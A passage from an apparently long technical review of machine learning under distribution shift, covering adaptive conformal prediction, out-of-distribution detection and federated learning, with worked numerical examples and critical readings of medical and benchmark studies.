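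In a second, harder test, Barber and colleagues used 1,119 counties in the US Eastern time zone to predict how the Democratic vote changed between 2016 and 2020 in the other 1,957 counties. They gave more weight to counties that had resembled the target county demographically in 2016. The target coverage was 90%. The standard method achieved 74.3%, a weighted threshold 82.0%, and a weighted threshold and model together 84.0%. Together, the weights removed more than half of the shortfall, but the error rate was still about one in six instead of one in ten. Demographic similarity evidently didn't capture all the differences between the regions.

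These results come from simple regression models with a few features, so they are weak evidence about image classifiers. Newer work such as *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tries to handle the shift using unlabelled data from the new source, which is useful when labels are expensive.

### Adjusting the error level as answers arrive

If the right answer becomes known after each prediction, the system can correct its own coverage. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α with a level αₜ that changes after every prediction:

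αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A lower level means a higher threshold and larger sets.

With a target of α = 0.1, a step of γ = 0.05 and a starting level of 0.1, a miss changes the level by 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = −0.045, to 0.055. A hit changes it by 0.05 × 0.1 = +0.005, to 0.105. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the level has no net change only if one set in ten misses.

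The level can't drift away for ever. Once it is below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so the next prediction is a hit and the level rises. Once it is above 1, the set is empty, so the next prediction is a miss and the level falls. It follows that after T predictions

|share of misses − α| ≤ ( max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ ) / (Tγ)

With the numbers above, the right side is 19/T, so after 1,000 predictions the share of misses must be between 8.1% and 11.9%. This holds for any sequence of data, including one chosen by an opponent, as long as the system receives the true answers.

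Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, with a step of 0.005. They examined 12 stocks and showed four for which a fixed level clearly failed. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage with a fixed level dropped far below 90% during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. They also predicted county votes in the 2020 election, ordering the counties from east to west. Coverage with a fixed level dipped whenever the predictions reached a new time zone, while the adaptive level kept it near 90%. They didn't report the width of the intervals in either test, so it isn't clear how much wider the intervals had to become.

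The long-run error rate can be on target even if errors are frequent for long stretches. With a step of 0.005, the limit above allows as many as 231 misses in the first 500 predictions. Sets that are far too large can also offset misses in the average. For example, a forecaster who gives every possible answer on nine days and no answer on the tenth has exactly 90% coverage but gives the user no information. The update rule can produce a mild version of this problem. In the worked example, three misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next seven sets include every possible answer.

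Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, acknowledge the problem of cancellation and credit Bastani and colleagues with pointing it out. Their method runs eight copies of the update, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, and gives the most weight to those that have done best recently. They prove that over any stretch of a chosen length, the level stays close on average to the ideal level if the ideal level doesn't move much. In simulations, the method adapted to sudden jumps faster than two rival methods but did slightly worse when nothing changed. The practical version no longer guarantees exactly 90% coverage in the long run, but they found the discrepancy too small to matter in their examples.

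Improving the model is the best way to shrink oversized sets. Gibbs and Candès recommend refitting it on the latest data at each step, and the narrower electricity intervals support this. A set that includes every possible answer can still be useful if it prompts someone to check the case and doesn't occur too often.

Neither version helps if the correct answers arrive too late. A stock's volatility is known the next day, but a hospital may wait weeks to learn whether a scan showed a tumour, while the model assesses many more patients. In 2021 Gibbs and Candès listed answers that arrive late or in large batches among the problems they had not solved.

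## Can a model recognise inputs it should decline?

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and leaves the other cases to a person, which avoids some mistakes. The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a review. If a mistake is ten times as bad as having a doctor review the case, the model should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 10%.

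Coverage here means the share of cases the model answers, though conformal prediction uses the word differently. Risk is the error rate among the answered cases, and a risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every level of coverage. Suppose a model makes ten predictions, and the ones ranked fifth, eighth and tenth by confidence are wrong.

| Coverage | 40% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
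| Errors among the answers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Risk | 0% | 20% | 14% | 25% | 30% |
| Risk if the three errors ranked last | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 30% |

If the ranking were random, the risk would average 30% at every level of coverage. A stricter threshold doesn't always lower the risk. Going from seven answers to five raises it from 14% to 20%, because the model would have answered the two extra declined cases correctly.

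The curve depends only on the order of the predictions, so a badly calibrated model can still have a good one. But a threshold chosen on familiar data will let too many errors through if the model becomes overconfident after a shift.

### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of finding inputs unlike the training data. Some of these, like the lorry shown to the model that classifies cats, dogs and foxes, belong to none of the model's classes. A detector computes a novelty score for each input and flags any that score above a threshold.

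The simplest score uses the highest class probability, and flags an input when that probability is low. According to *SABRE* (2026), this was the earliest such score for trained networks and is still the most cited. The energy score uses the logits z instead:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, but the energy is −2.4 in the first case and −12.4 in the second. The energy therefore retains the overall size of the logits, which the softmax discards. This size tends to be larger for familiar inputs.

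Other scores measure distance in feature space, meaning the list of numbers that the network's last internal layer computes for each input. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class average μ_c, adjusted for how much each feature normally varies:

min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here h(x) is the list of features and Σ describes their spread and correlations within a class. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. A difference of 5 from the class average in the first feature adds 25 to the score, but the same difference in the second adds only 0.25. Nearest-neighbour scores use the distance to the closest training examples instead of the class averages.

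### Why density models can prefer foreign images

A density model learns the probability density p(x) of the training inputs, but flagging inputs with a low density can miss unfamiliar ones. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that density models trained on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. The pixel values of the house numbers had a similar average but varied less.

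A model can assign a higher density to a foreign image than to a familiar one. Suppose it generates images of 1,000 values, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The logarithm of an image's density is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is about 1,000 for a familiar image and about 250 for a foreign image whose values have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the foreign image's density is about e³⁷⁵ times as high. The model would still almost never generate the foreign image. Nearly all the images it generates have sums between 850 and 1,150, because images in that range are vastly more numerous, although each has a lower density.

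A developer could also flag images with unusually high density. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that p(x) is still the wrong quantity. The probability that x is novel depends on the ratio p(x | novel) / p(x), which p(x) alone doesn't determine. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct density model gives −2 and +2 the same novelty score. When one familiar and one novel value are drawn at random, it gives the novel one the higher score 85.5% of the time. A model centred far below 0 fits the familiar data badly, but it gives the highest scores to high values and ranks the pair correctly 92.1% of the time. Only a developer who already knew that novel values are high would choose that model.

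### Measures, and the rarity of novel inputs

The percentages in that example are values of the AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the sepsis studies. Random guessing scores 50%.

Another common measure, FPR@95, is defined in two ways. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, set the threshold to catch 95% of novel inputs, then count the familiar inputs wrongly flagged. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then counts the novel inputs wrongly accepted. Figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

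Neither the AUROC nor FPR@95 depends on how common novel inputs are, but the share of flags that are correct does. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are novel, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 95 correct flags and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones, so only 16% of its 590 flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 1%. The detector may still be worth having, since checking 590 inputs at random would find only about six novel ones.

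Detectors often do much worse than this. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, detectors that used scores based on the logits accepted over 60% of the novel ones. With the same 10,000 inputs, such a detector would raise 495 false flags and fewer than 40 correct ones.

### Near and far

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on standard image collections. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for five of them. ASH removes many of the network's internal signals and rescales the rest before computing a score.

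| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

For CIFAR-10, "near" means photographs of other objects, and "far" means digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the researchers sorted the collections of novel images by how difficult they were for detectors, so the sorting itself explains part of any gap between near and far results. No method did best everywhere. ASH was the best of these five on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10. Ensembles can help a little, as in Zamyatin and colleagues' test of CIFAR-10 against house numbers, where a deep ensemble raised the AUROC from 89.3% to 92.4%.

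Near inputs are still difficult to detect in 2026. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector based on CLIP. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 100.0% on handwritten digits and 91.8% on the objects in CIFAR-100. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it was 96.7% on textures and 84.2% on NINCO, a collection of near inputs.

The choice of detector also depends on how the network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks of the same design. SCALE, the detector with the best average rank, came only about fifth on a typical network. Several detectors did best or nearly best on the network with standard training, probably because their inventors had developed them on it. Training methods that raised accuracy above that network's 76% did not improve detection on average.

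### Patients and crystals

Results on image benchmarks are weak evidence of how well a method will work on medical records. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and from a collection of US hospitals. They left certain groups of patients out of the training data, then tested whether the models' uncertainty, or simple density models, could detect those patients. In the Boston data, the methods detected newborns but failed on every other group, including groups defined by ethnicity, diagnosis or type of admission.

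Most of the uncertainty methods also failed on obvious data errors. When Ulmer and colleagues multiplied one feature by up to 10,000, most models became more confident, so detection was worse than guessing. This happens because a classifier's confidence can keep growing with distance from its decision boundary. If a model's logit is half a patient's standardised blood pressure, a value of 1 gives a probability of 62%, but mistyping it as 100 gives almost 100%. The density models detected these errors.

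In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021) proposed tests for selecting a detector for a particular medical dataset. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) introduced a benchmark for comparing detectors on medical tables.

Detectors did no better in the latest tests outside image classification. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict properties of crystalline materials, such as stiffness. They created shifts by withholding materials with a certain composition or crystal shape from training, and tested 264 combinations of network, property and shift. The best detector's average AUROC was 53.1%. Even classifiers trained on labelled examples of familiar and novel materials averaged only about 54%, so in most cases the networks' features seem to hold little information about the shift. The detectors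 were somewhat better at finding large errors. On a scale where abstaining at random scores 0 and abstaining on the worst predictions first scores 1, their average scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.37.

### Unfamiliar or wrong?

In 111 of those 264 combinations, the networks' errors were no larger on the novel materials than on the familiar ones. In these cases, a perfect novelty detector would have flagged many good predictions. Ulmer and colleagues' hospital data show the same problem. Records from the two sources hardly overlapped, yet models trained on one predicted deaths well on the other. Emergency admissions were more dangerous because, when they were missing from training, the models predicted deaths less accurately for them and detection was barely better than guessing.

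Li and colleagues' main criticism is that a low class probability indicates that the model can't decide between known labels, which also happens with a familiar photograph showing two objects. Scores based on the logits distinguished such ImageNet photographs from novel images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, a classifier for cats and dogs may be confident about an aeroplane that happens to have features that distinguish cats from dogs.

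Krumpl and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. The table gives AUROC as a percentage. GRAM compares statistics from many of the network's layers with those the training images produced.

| Score | Familiar images: right or wrong answer | Novel images against familiar ones answered correctly | Novel images against familiar ones answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
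| Nearest neighbours | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

Of the three methods, GRAM is the most specialised in detecting unfamiliar images, and it is useless for finding mistakes on familiar ones. A hospital that mainly wants to catch wrong diagnoses would do better with the highest class probability, as long as most of its patients resemble those in the training data.

Natural shift makes the distinction harder to apply. Zhang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with damaged, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes, counting them as familiar. For near inputs, the AUROC of the highest class probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most methods lost more than 10 points. They regard flagging such images as a failure, because a blurred photo of a dog still shows a dog. But the network correctly classified only 54% of all the images counted as familiar,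 so some of those flags would have been useful.

### What no detector can promise

When familiar and novel inputs overlap, a detector can't fully separate them, even with complete knowledge of both distributions. For example, a camera that used to take 20% of its photographs at night might now take 60% at night. If a detector uses only whether a photograph was taken at night and may flag at most 5% of the old photographs, it can flag a quarter of the night ones. It then catches 0.25 × 60% = 15% of the new photographs, and no other rule with the same information and limit can do better. Zhang and colleagues' definition of out-of-distribution data excludes such cases, because it requires the data to lie almost entirely where familiar data have almost no probability.

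Even without overlap, nobody knows in advance where novel inputs will lie. A useful detector has to accept some inputs that differ from every training example, since no two photographs are identical. Any new kind of input that falls entirely within the accepted region will go undetected. Guaranteeing a detection rate therefore requires assuming which kinds of novel input can occur.

Li and colleagues' experiments show how much this assumption matters. Restricting the Mahalanobis score to the features most useful for one novel collection raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best features for one collection could make detection worse on others. Sometimes the network never learns the necessary features. After training on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a network gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%.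 The researchers call errors irreducible if a classifier trained on both familiar and novel inputs still makes them. The word "irreducible" is slightly too strong, because their classifier was linear and a more flexible one might separate more of the inputs.

Developers can train the network on examples that belong to none of its classes, teaching it to give every class equal probability for them. This method, outlier exposure, had the best AUROC on near inputs for CIFAR-100 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, at 88.3%. However, its training examples resembled one of the near collections, and it had no such advantage on far inputs. It can also make natural shift more harmful, and in Li and colleagues' test it lowered accuracy on changed images of known classes by over 10 points.

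### Attackers who know the detector

Carlini and Wagner showed in 2017 that attackers who know how a detector works can defeat many of the published ones. Instead of only raising the classifier's loss ℓ, the attacker looks for a change δ within the budget that maximises

ℓ(f(x + δ), y) − λ s(x + δ)

where s is the novelty score and λ sets how much weight the attacker puts on avoiding detection. The detector adds a second condition for the attacker to meet, but an image has thousands of pixels to adjust.

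Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Inkawhich and colleagues, which found that adding a detector gives attackers more to attack, and they warn that attacks can easily defeat existing methods. An attacker can also make familiar inputs look novel, which wastes the reviewers' time. Doing this to a tenth of the familiar inputs in the base-rate example would add about 940 false flags and reduce the share of flags that are correct from 16% to 6%.

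## Does federated learning produce models that hold up at new sites?

Training data from a single hospital covers one local population, a few scanners and one way of keeping records. Data from twenty hospitals would be more varied, but privacy rules often stop them from pooling it. Federated learning lets them train a shared model while each keeps its own data. How well that model works at a new hospital depends on whether the training hospitals have similar patients and equipment, and on how much accuracy the model loses because the data isn't pooled.

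### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging, for phones. Phones hold private messages and photographs, and many have slow connections, so the method has to work with few rounds of communication. Training minimises the average loss over all n examples. If client k has nₖ of them and an average loss of Fₖ(w) on its own examples, the average loss is

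F(w) = Σₖ (nₖ / n) Fₖ(w)

where w is the network's weights. One round goes as follows.

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current weights.
2. Each chosen client trains the network on its own data for a set number of passes.
3. The client sends its new weights wₖ to the server and keeps the data.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each client in proportion to its number of examples:

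w ← Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

In step 4, the sum and n cover only the clients chosen in that round. If a client with 100 examples returns 0.2 for some weight and a client with 300 examples returns 0.6, the new value is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5.

When all clients take part and each makes a single gradient step on all its data, the result is the same as one step on the pooled data. Longer local training reduces communication. McMahan and colleagues shuffled pictures of handwritten digits, divided them evenly among 100 clients, and trained a small network to 99% accuracy. This took 626 rounds with one local step per round, but 18 when each client made 20 passes through its data in small batches.

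It isn't obvious that averaging the weights of separately trained networks should produce a good network. McMahan and colleagues got a bad one when they averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights. When the two had started from the same weights and learned from different data, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either of them. Federated averaging gives all clients the same starting weights in every round.

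### What unlike clients do to the average

Local training can move the shared model away from the best compromise, a problem called client drift. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and is trained by two clients with equal amounts of data. One client's loss is ½w², which is lowest at w = 0, and the other's is 5(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. The slope of the combined loss is w + 10(w − 1), which is zero at w = 10/11 ≈ 0.91. The best shared value is close to 1 because the second client's loss rises ten times as steeply.

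If each client trains to its own optimum, the server receives 0 and 1 and averages them to 0.5 in every round. These values show where each client's loss is lowest but not how steeply it rises, so averaging them gives the client with the flatter loss too much influence. The average loss at 0.5 is 0.69, three times the 0.23 at the best shared value.

Less local training causes less drift. With a learning rate of 0.05, each local step multiplies the first client's distance from its optimum by 0.95 and the second client's by 0.5. With s local steps per round, the shared weight eventually settles at

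w = (1 − 0.5ˢ) / (2 − 0.95ˢ − 0.5ˢ)

| Local steps per round | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final shared value | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Further rounds don't improve these values, so here the clients can save communication only by accepting a worse model.

Real networks have many weights and may be less affected. McMahan and colleagues also divided the digits so that most clients had only two of the ten. With 20 local passes in small batches, the network still reached 99% accuracy, but it needed 173 rounds instead of 18. When they trained a model to predict the next character of text in Shakespeare's plays, very long local training made progress stall or reverse. Yet with moderate local training, the model reached the target in 41 rounds when the plays were divided by speaking role, compared with 192 when they were split evenly. McMahan and colleagues suggest this is because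 a few roles have a lot of text to learn from.

### Correcting the drift

FedProx, a method from 2018, adds a penalty for moving away from the weights w₀ that the server sent. Each client minimises

Fₖ(w) + (μ/2) ‖w − w₀‖²

In the two-client example, training each client to the optimum of this new loss gives a final shared value of 0.65 for μ = 1, 0.85 for μ = 10 and 0.90 for μ = 100. A stronger penalty also slows training. With μ = 10 the remaining distance to the final value shrinks by about 30% per round, and with μ = 100 by about 5%.

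SCAFFOLD, from 2019, corrects the direction of each local step instead. Client k keeps an estimate cₖ of its own gradient, the server keeps the average c of these estimates, and the local step becomes

w ← w − η ( ∇Fₖ(w) − cₖ + c )

At the best shared value of 0.91, the two clients' slopes are +0.91 and −0.91, and their average is zero. If the estimates are up to date, the correction cancels each client's slope exactly, so neither client moves, however many local steps it takes. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026) note in *FEDERAGE* that the correction requires clients and server to exchange a second list of numbers as long as the model in every round. A phone that rarely takes part will also have an outdated estimate.

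Both methods bring the shared model closer to the one that training on pooled data would produce. This helps a new hospital only if the pooled model would have worked well there.

### Keeping part of the model local

Other methods let the clients' models differ. FedBN, from 2021, leaves each hospital its own normalisation layers and averages all the other weights across hospitals, much as AdvProp keeps separate feature averages for clean and altered images. Hospitals with different scanners can have different averages for the same feature, and a shared average would suit none of them. A new hospital can compute its own feature averages and spreads from unlabelled scans, but the normalisation layers also contain trained weights, which it must get from elsewhere.

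Personal models extend the idea to larger parts of the network. In a common version, described by Park, Joe and colleagues (2026) in *Fed-ADE*, clients share the feature-extraction layers and keep their final layers local. If the whole model is personal, each client in the example above uses its own optimum, 0 or 1, and has no loss. But a third client would have no basis for choosing between the two. Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, warn that personal models often generalise poorly to new clients. Clustered methods train one model for each group of similar clients, so a new client has to find the right group.

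### Training for the worst mixture of clients

Mohri and colleagues proposed agnostic federated learning in 2019 for cases where nobody knows which clients' data the model will face. It minimises the loss on the worst mixture of the clients' distributions:

min over w of max over λ of Σₖ λₖ Fₖ(w)

where the shares λₖ are at least zero and add up to 1. This is group DRO with clients in place of groups. In the two-client example it gives w ≈ 0.76, where both clients have a loss of 0.29. At 0.91 the losses are 0.41 and 0.04. The choice of 0.76 guarantees a loss of at most 0.29 on any mixture of the two clients' data. A new site with patients unlike those of any client gets no guarantee.

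Rahimi and Kalogerias point out that Mohri and colleagues' method assumes the server can reach every client during training and set its weight. In practice some phones are often offline, and the server may not know how often. Rahimi and Kalogerias prove that plain averaging then minimises a loss that weights clients by how often they take part. If the first client in the example takes part six times as often as the second, the best value for this loss is 0.625 instead of 0.91.

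Rahimi and Kalogerias's method, FEDERAGE, has each client minimise a mixture of its average loss and the average of its worst losses. In the earlier example of ten losses, eight of 0.1 and two of 2.0, the average is 0.48 and the worst fifth averages 2.0, so an equal mixture is 1.24. The method gives hard examples more weight, which they argue indirectly helps clients that rarely take part. They report better accuracy and fairness than earlier methods on three benchmarks. With the example's settings, an equal mixture and the worst fifth, the theoretical limit on the error remaining after a given number of rounds is three times as high as for plain averaging.

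### Clients whose data change over time

A client's data may also drift during training or afterwards. Li and colleagues' method, FEROMA, summarises each client's current data in a short list of statistics, called a profile, with noise added to protect privacy. A client whose data have changed starts from models trained on similar data, whichever clients trained them. Each earlier model's weight is proportional to e^(−d), where d is the distance between the two profiles. If three earlier profiles lie at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 3, their models get weights of 56%, 41% and 3%. A threshold can remove the third model, which changes the other two weights to 57% and 43%.

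FEROMA can also serve new clients that have no labels, by computing a profile from their inputs and assigning the model that matches it most closely. Li and colleagues report average accuracy gains of up to 12 percentage points over the best of ten other methods on six benchmarks. But a profile based only on inputs can't show whether the correct labels for those inputs have changed.

Fed-ADE keeps training after deployment, when clients have only unlabelled data. Each client adjusts its learning rate according to how fast its data seem to be changing:

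η = η_min + (η_max − η_min) · S

S lies between 0 and 1 and is the average of two measures, the change in the model's predictions and the change in its internal features. The prediction measure is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between successive average predictions. If the average prediction goes from 80% "cat" and 20% "dog" to 50% each, this measure is 0.14. If the features don't change, S is 0.07, and a learning rate that can range from 0.001 to 0.1 is set to 0.008.

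Each client estimates its loss without labels by using the label-shift correction from the start of this report, which can fail under other kinds of shift. At the fever clinic, once 70% of patients have a fever, the correction would estimate that 60% are ill. That is right in the outbreak, but in the referral case only 35% are ill. Park and colleagues still report consistent improvements under both covariate shift and label shift, so the error may often be tolerable.

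### What a gain over one hospital measures

Most medical studies compare a federated model with models trained at single hospitals. Their difference in accuracy has two parts:

federated − single-site = (pooled − single-site) + (federated − pooled)

The first bracket is the value of more, and more varied, data. The second is the effect of federation itself, which is usually zero or negative because pooled training can use the same examples without drift. If a single-site model scores 0.80, a pooled one 0.93 and a federated one 0.91, the study reports a gain of 0.11, but federation itself lowered the score by 0.02. The gain of 0.11 is still the figure that matters for hospitals that can't pool their data, but it isn't evidence that federated training makes a model more robust than ordinary training on the same data.

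Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19*, trained a model called EXAM at 20 institutions on four continents. It predicts how much oxygen support a patient will need 24 and 72 hours after arriving at the emergency department. Its inputs are a chest X-ray and 19 items from the patient's record, such as age, oxygen saturation and blood tests. The institutions had 16,148 cases in all, and the researchers did not carefully standardise the data between sites.

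The table gives average AUCs for the 24-hour prediction. It covers 18 institutions and excludes two others, because one had only 72-hour outcomes and the other had only patients who needed no extra oxygen.

| Test data | Single-site models | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| The site's own patients | 0.795 | 0.920 |
| Patients from all the sites | 0.667 | 0.920 |

EXAM did better than the local model at all 18 sites. The AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.938 at the site with the most cases and from 0.542 to 0.875 at the site with the largest gain. Some of the individual results are imprecise. One site's test set had 20 patients, two of them severe cases, so the AUC for severe cases depends on 36 pairs of patients. An increase from 0.694 to 0.833 there means EXAM ranked five more pairs correctly.

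Dayan and colleagues call the improvement from 0.667 to 0.920 a 38% gain in generalisability. However, each single-site model was tested mostly on data from hospitals it hadn't trained on, while EXAM had trained on data from all the hospitals in the test. The comparison shows that a model trained at one hospital often works badly at another, but it doesn't test EXAM at a new site.

A small hospital could also borrow a larger hospital's model. Dayan and colleagues tried this at one site, using five models from the Boston area to predict whether patients would need at least high-flow oxygen after 72 hours. The borrowed models had an average AUC of 0.922, compared with 0.927 for the site's own model and 0.977 for EXAM. EXAM again had the advantage of training on that site's data.

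EXAM was also tested at three other Massachusetts hospitals, which had not helped train it. Its average AUC there was 0.944 for 24-hour predictions and 0.924 for 72-hour predictions, higher than its average at the training sites. At the largest of the three, it identified 95% of the patients who would need a ventilator or die within 24 hours, and correctly ruled out 88% of the others. This is good evidence that EXAM works at new hospitals in Massachusetts, but weaker evidence for hospitals elsewhere, because five of the 20 training sites were in the Boston area. Dayan and colleagues disclose that several of them work for NVIDIA, the chip maker that organised the study.

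A larger 2022 study by Pati and colleagues used scans of 6,314 patients with glioblastoma, a rare brain cancer, from 71 sites on six continents. Compared with a network trained on public scans, their federated network was 33% better at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons would target and 23% better at outlining the whole tumour. It also did better at sites that took no part in training. The public collection was far smaller, so this comparison, too, mainly shows the benefit of more and broader data. For a rare disease, federated learning may be the only way to get that benefit.

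### Who gains most

In a more recent study, the benefit depended on the hospital's size and the type of model. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) used records of 17,022 patients from 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised the average AUC by 0.060 for a neural network and 0.053 for a random forest (a large set of decision trees), but by only 0.002 for logistic regression. The substantial gains were mostly in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. We would expect this pattern if the number of examples matters most, because logistic regression has few weights to estimate and large hospitals already have enough data. A hospital with thousands of patients may gain little accuracy on its own patients from federated training.

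Measuring how a model would do elsewhere requires tests at sites outside the federation, because a hospital's gain on its own patients doesn't show this. *Federated deep learning for detecting COVID-19 lung abnormalities in CT* describes a model trained at three hospitals in Hong Kong and tested on four datasets from mainland China and Germany. The researchers report good generalisation, but the study had only 132 patients. McMahan and colleagues ran a much larger test on new clients, training a model to predict the next word in posts by over 500,000 authors and testing it on 100,000 posts by other people. Since all the posts came from the same social network, the test authors as a group probably differed little from the training authors.

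Success rates are even harder to interpret without a comparison. RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here's a Multilateral Alternative* (2026) reports an 80% success rate for a Taiwanese financial company's federated fraud detector, but doesn't give the rate for a model trained by one firm alone or on pooled data.

### Federated against pooled training

McMahan and colleagues compared federated and pooled training on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They shuffled the photographs and divided them evenly among 100 clients, so every client had the same kinds of picture. Pooled training reached 86% accuracy, and federated averaging reached 85% with about a hundredth of the communication rounds. This shows that federation need not lose much accuracy when clients have similar data, which is the easiest case and unlikely among hospitals.

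Bai, Bagchi and Inouye's 2023 benchmark covers the harder case in which clients differ from one another and the test domain is new to all of them. It includes 14 methods and seven datasets. Large performance gaps remained, especially when there were many clients, when clients differed greatly from one another, or when the data were more realistic.

Even a federated model as good as a pooled one may fail at a new site. Koh and colleagues trained a tumour model in the ordinary way, on pooled slides from several hospitals, and it lost 23 points of accuracy at a new hospital. Federated training on the same slides would have to overcome the same gap, and client drift might widen it.

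### When recall collapses but the ranking doesn't

In *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026) found a large difference between federated and pooled training. They trained logistic regression to detect attacks and faults in records of device activity, with the data divided among ten clients. Eight clients had industrial and other connected devices, and two had medical devices and patient alerts. About 95% of the medical test records were anomalous, compared with 47% of the others. A record counted as anomalous if the model gave it a probability of at least 50%.

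The table includes a version of the federated model that the researchers recalibrated after training. Recall is the share of anomalies the model catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Measure | Central training | Federated | Federated, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all devices | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Precision, all devices | 0.969 | 0.998 | 0.949 |
| Recall, all devices | 0.993 | 0.530 | 0.999 |
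| Recall, medical devices | 0.995 | 0.290 | 0.990 |
| Recall, other devices | 0.992 | 0.917 | 0.995 |

The federated model missed 7,246 anomalies, while the centrally trained model missed 101. The AUC didn't change because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a model gives every anomaly a 40% probability and every normal record 10%, its AUC is a perfect 1, but with a threshold of 50% it catches no anomalies. The federated model's probabilities for medical anomalies were much too low, and its expected calibration error on the medical records was 66 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for the centrally trained model.

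Client drift probably explains much of this. The loss of a logistic regression has a single lowest point, so federated training with one small step per round should eventually arrive at the same model as central training. Here each client trained for several steps per round on its own mix of anomalies, and the shared model never converged. Overall recall was above 0.99 in the first four rounds, 0.98 in round 12, 0.37 in round 19 and 0.53 in round 20, the last. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on when the researchers stopped training. They suggest FedProx would make training steadier but didn't test it.

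Robalino-Díaz and colleagues recalibrated the model with Platt scaling, which multiplies each logit by one constant and adds another, both chosen to fit labelled data. Unlike temperature scaling, this can move a probability across 50%. Recalibration restored recall almost completely, so they conclude that poor calibration caused most of the loss.

This is too optimistic for the medical devices. When 95% of records are anomalous, a rule that flags everything has perfect recall and 95% precision. The recalibrated model came close to doing that. The published scores imply that it flagged about 380 of the roughly 490 normal medical records, and that the central model flagged nearly nine in ten. The uncorrected federated model flagged almost none of the normal records but missed 71% of the anomalies. None of the three would be much use to a hospital that needs to tell normal from anomalous device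 activity.

One of the inputs the researchers describe is the proportion of anomalous events in each record, which nearly reveals the correct label and may explain the high AUC. The paper's tables also give inconsistent sizes for the clients. One lists 113 records in total for the first client, and another lists 3,049 test records for the same client. The experiment is still a useful warning that federated training can ruin a decision threshold without changing the AUC, which is the main measure in the EXAM and Brazilian studies. But it tests the model on data from the same ten clients that trained it, so it doesn't show how the model would perform at a new site.

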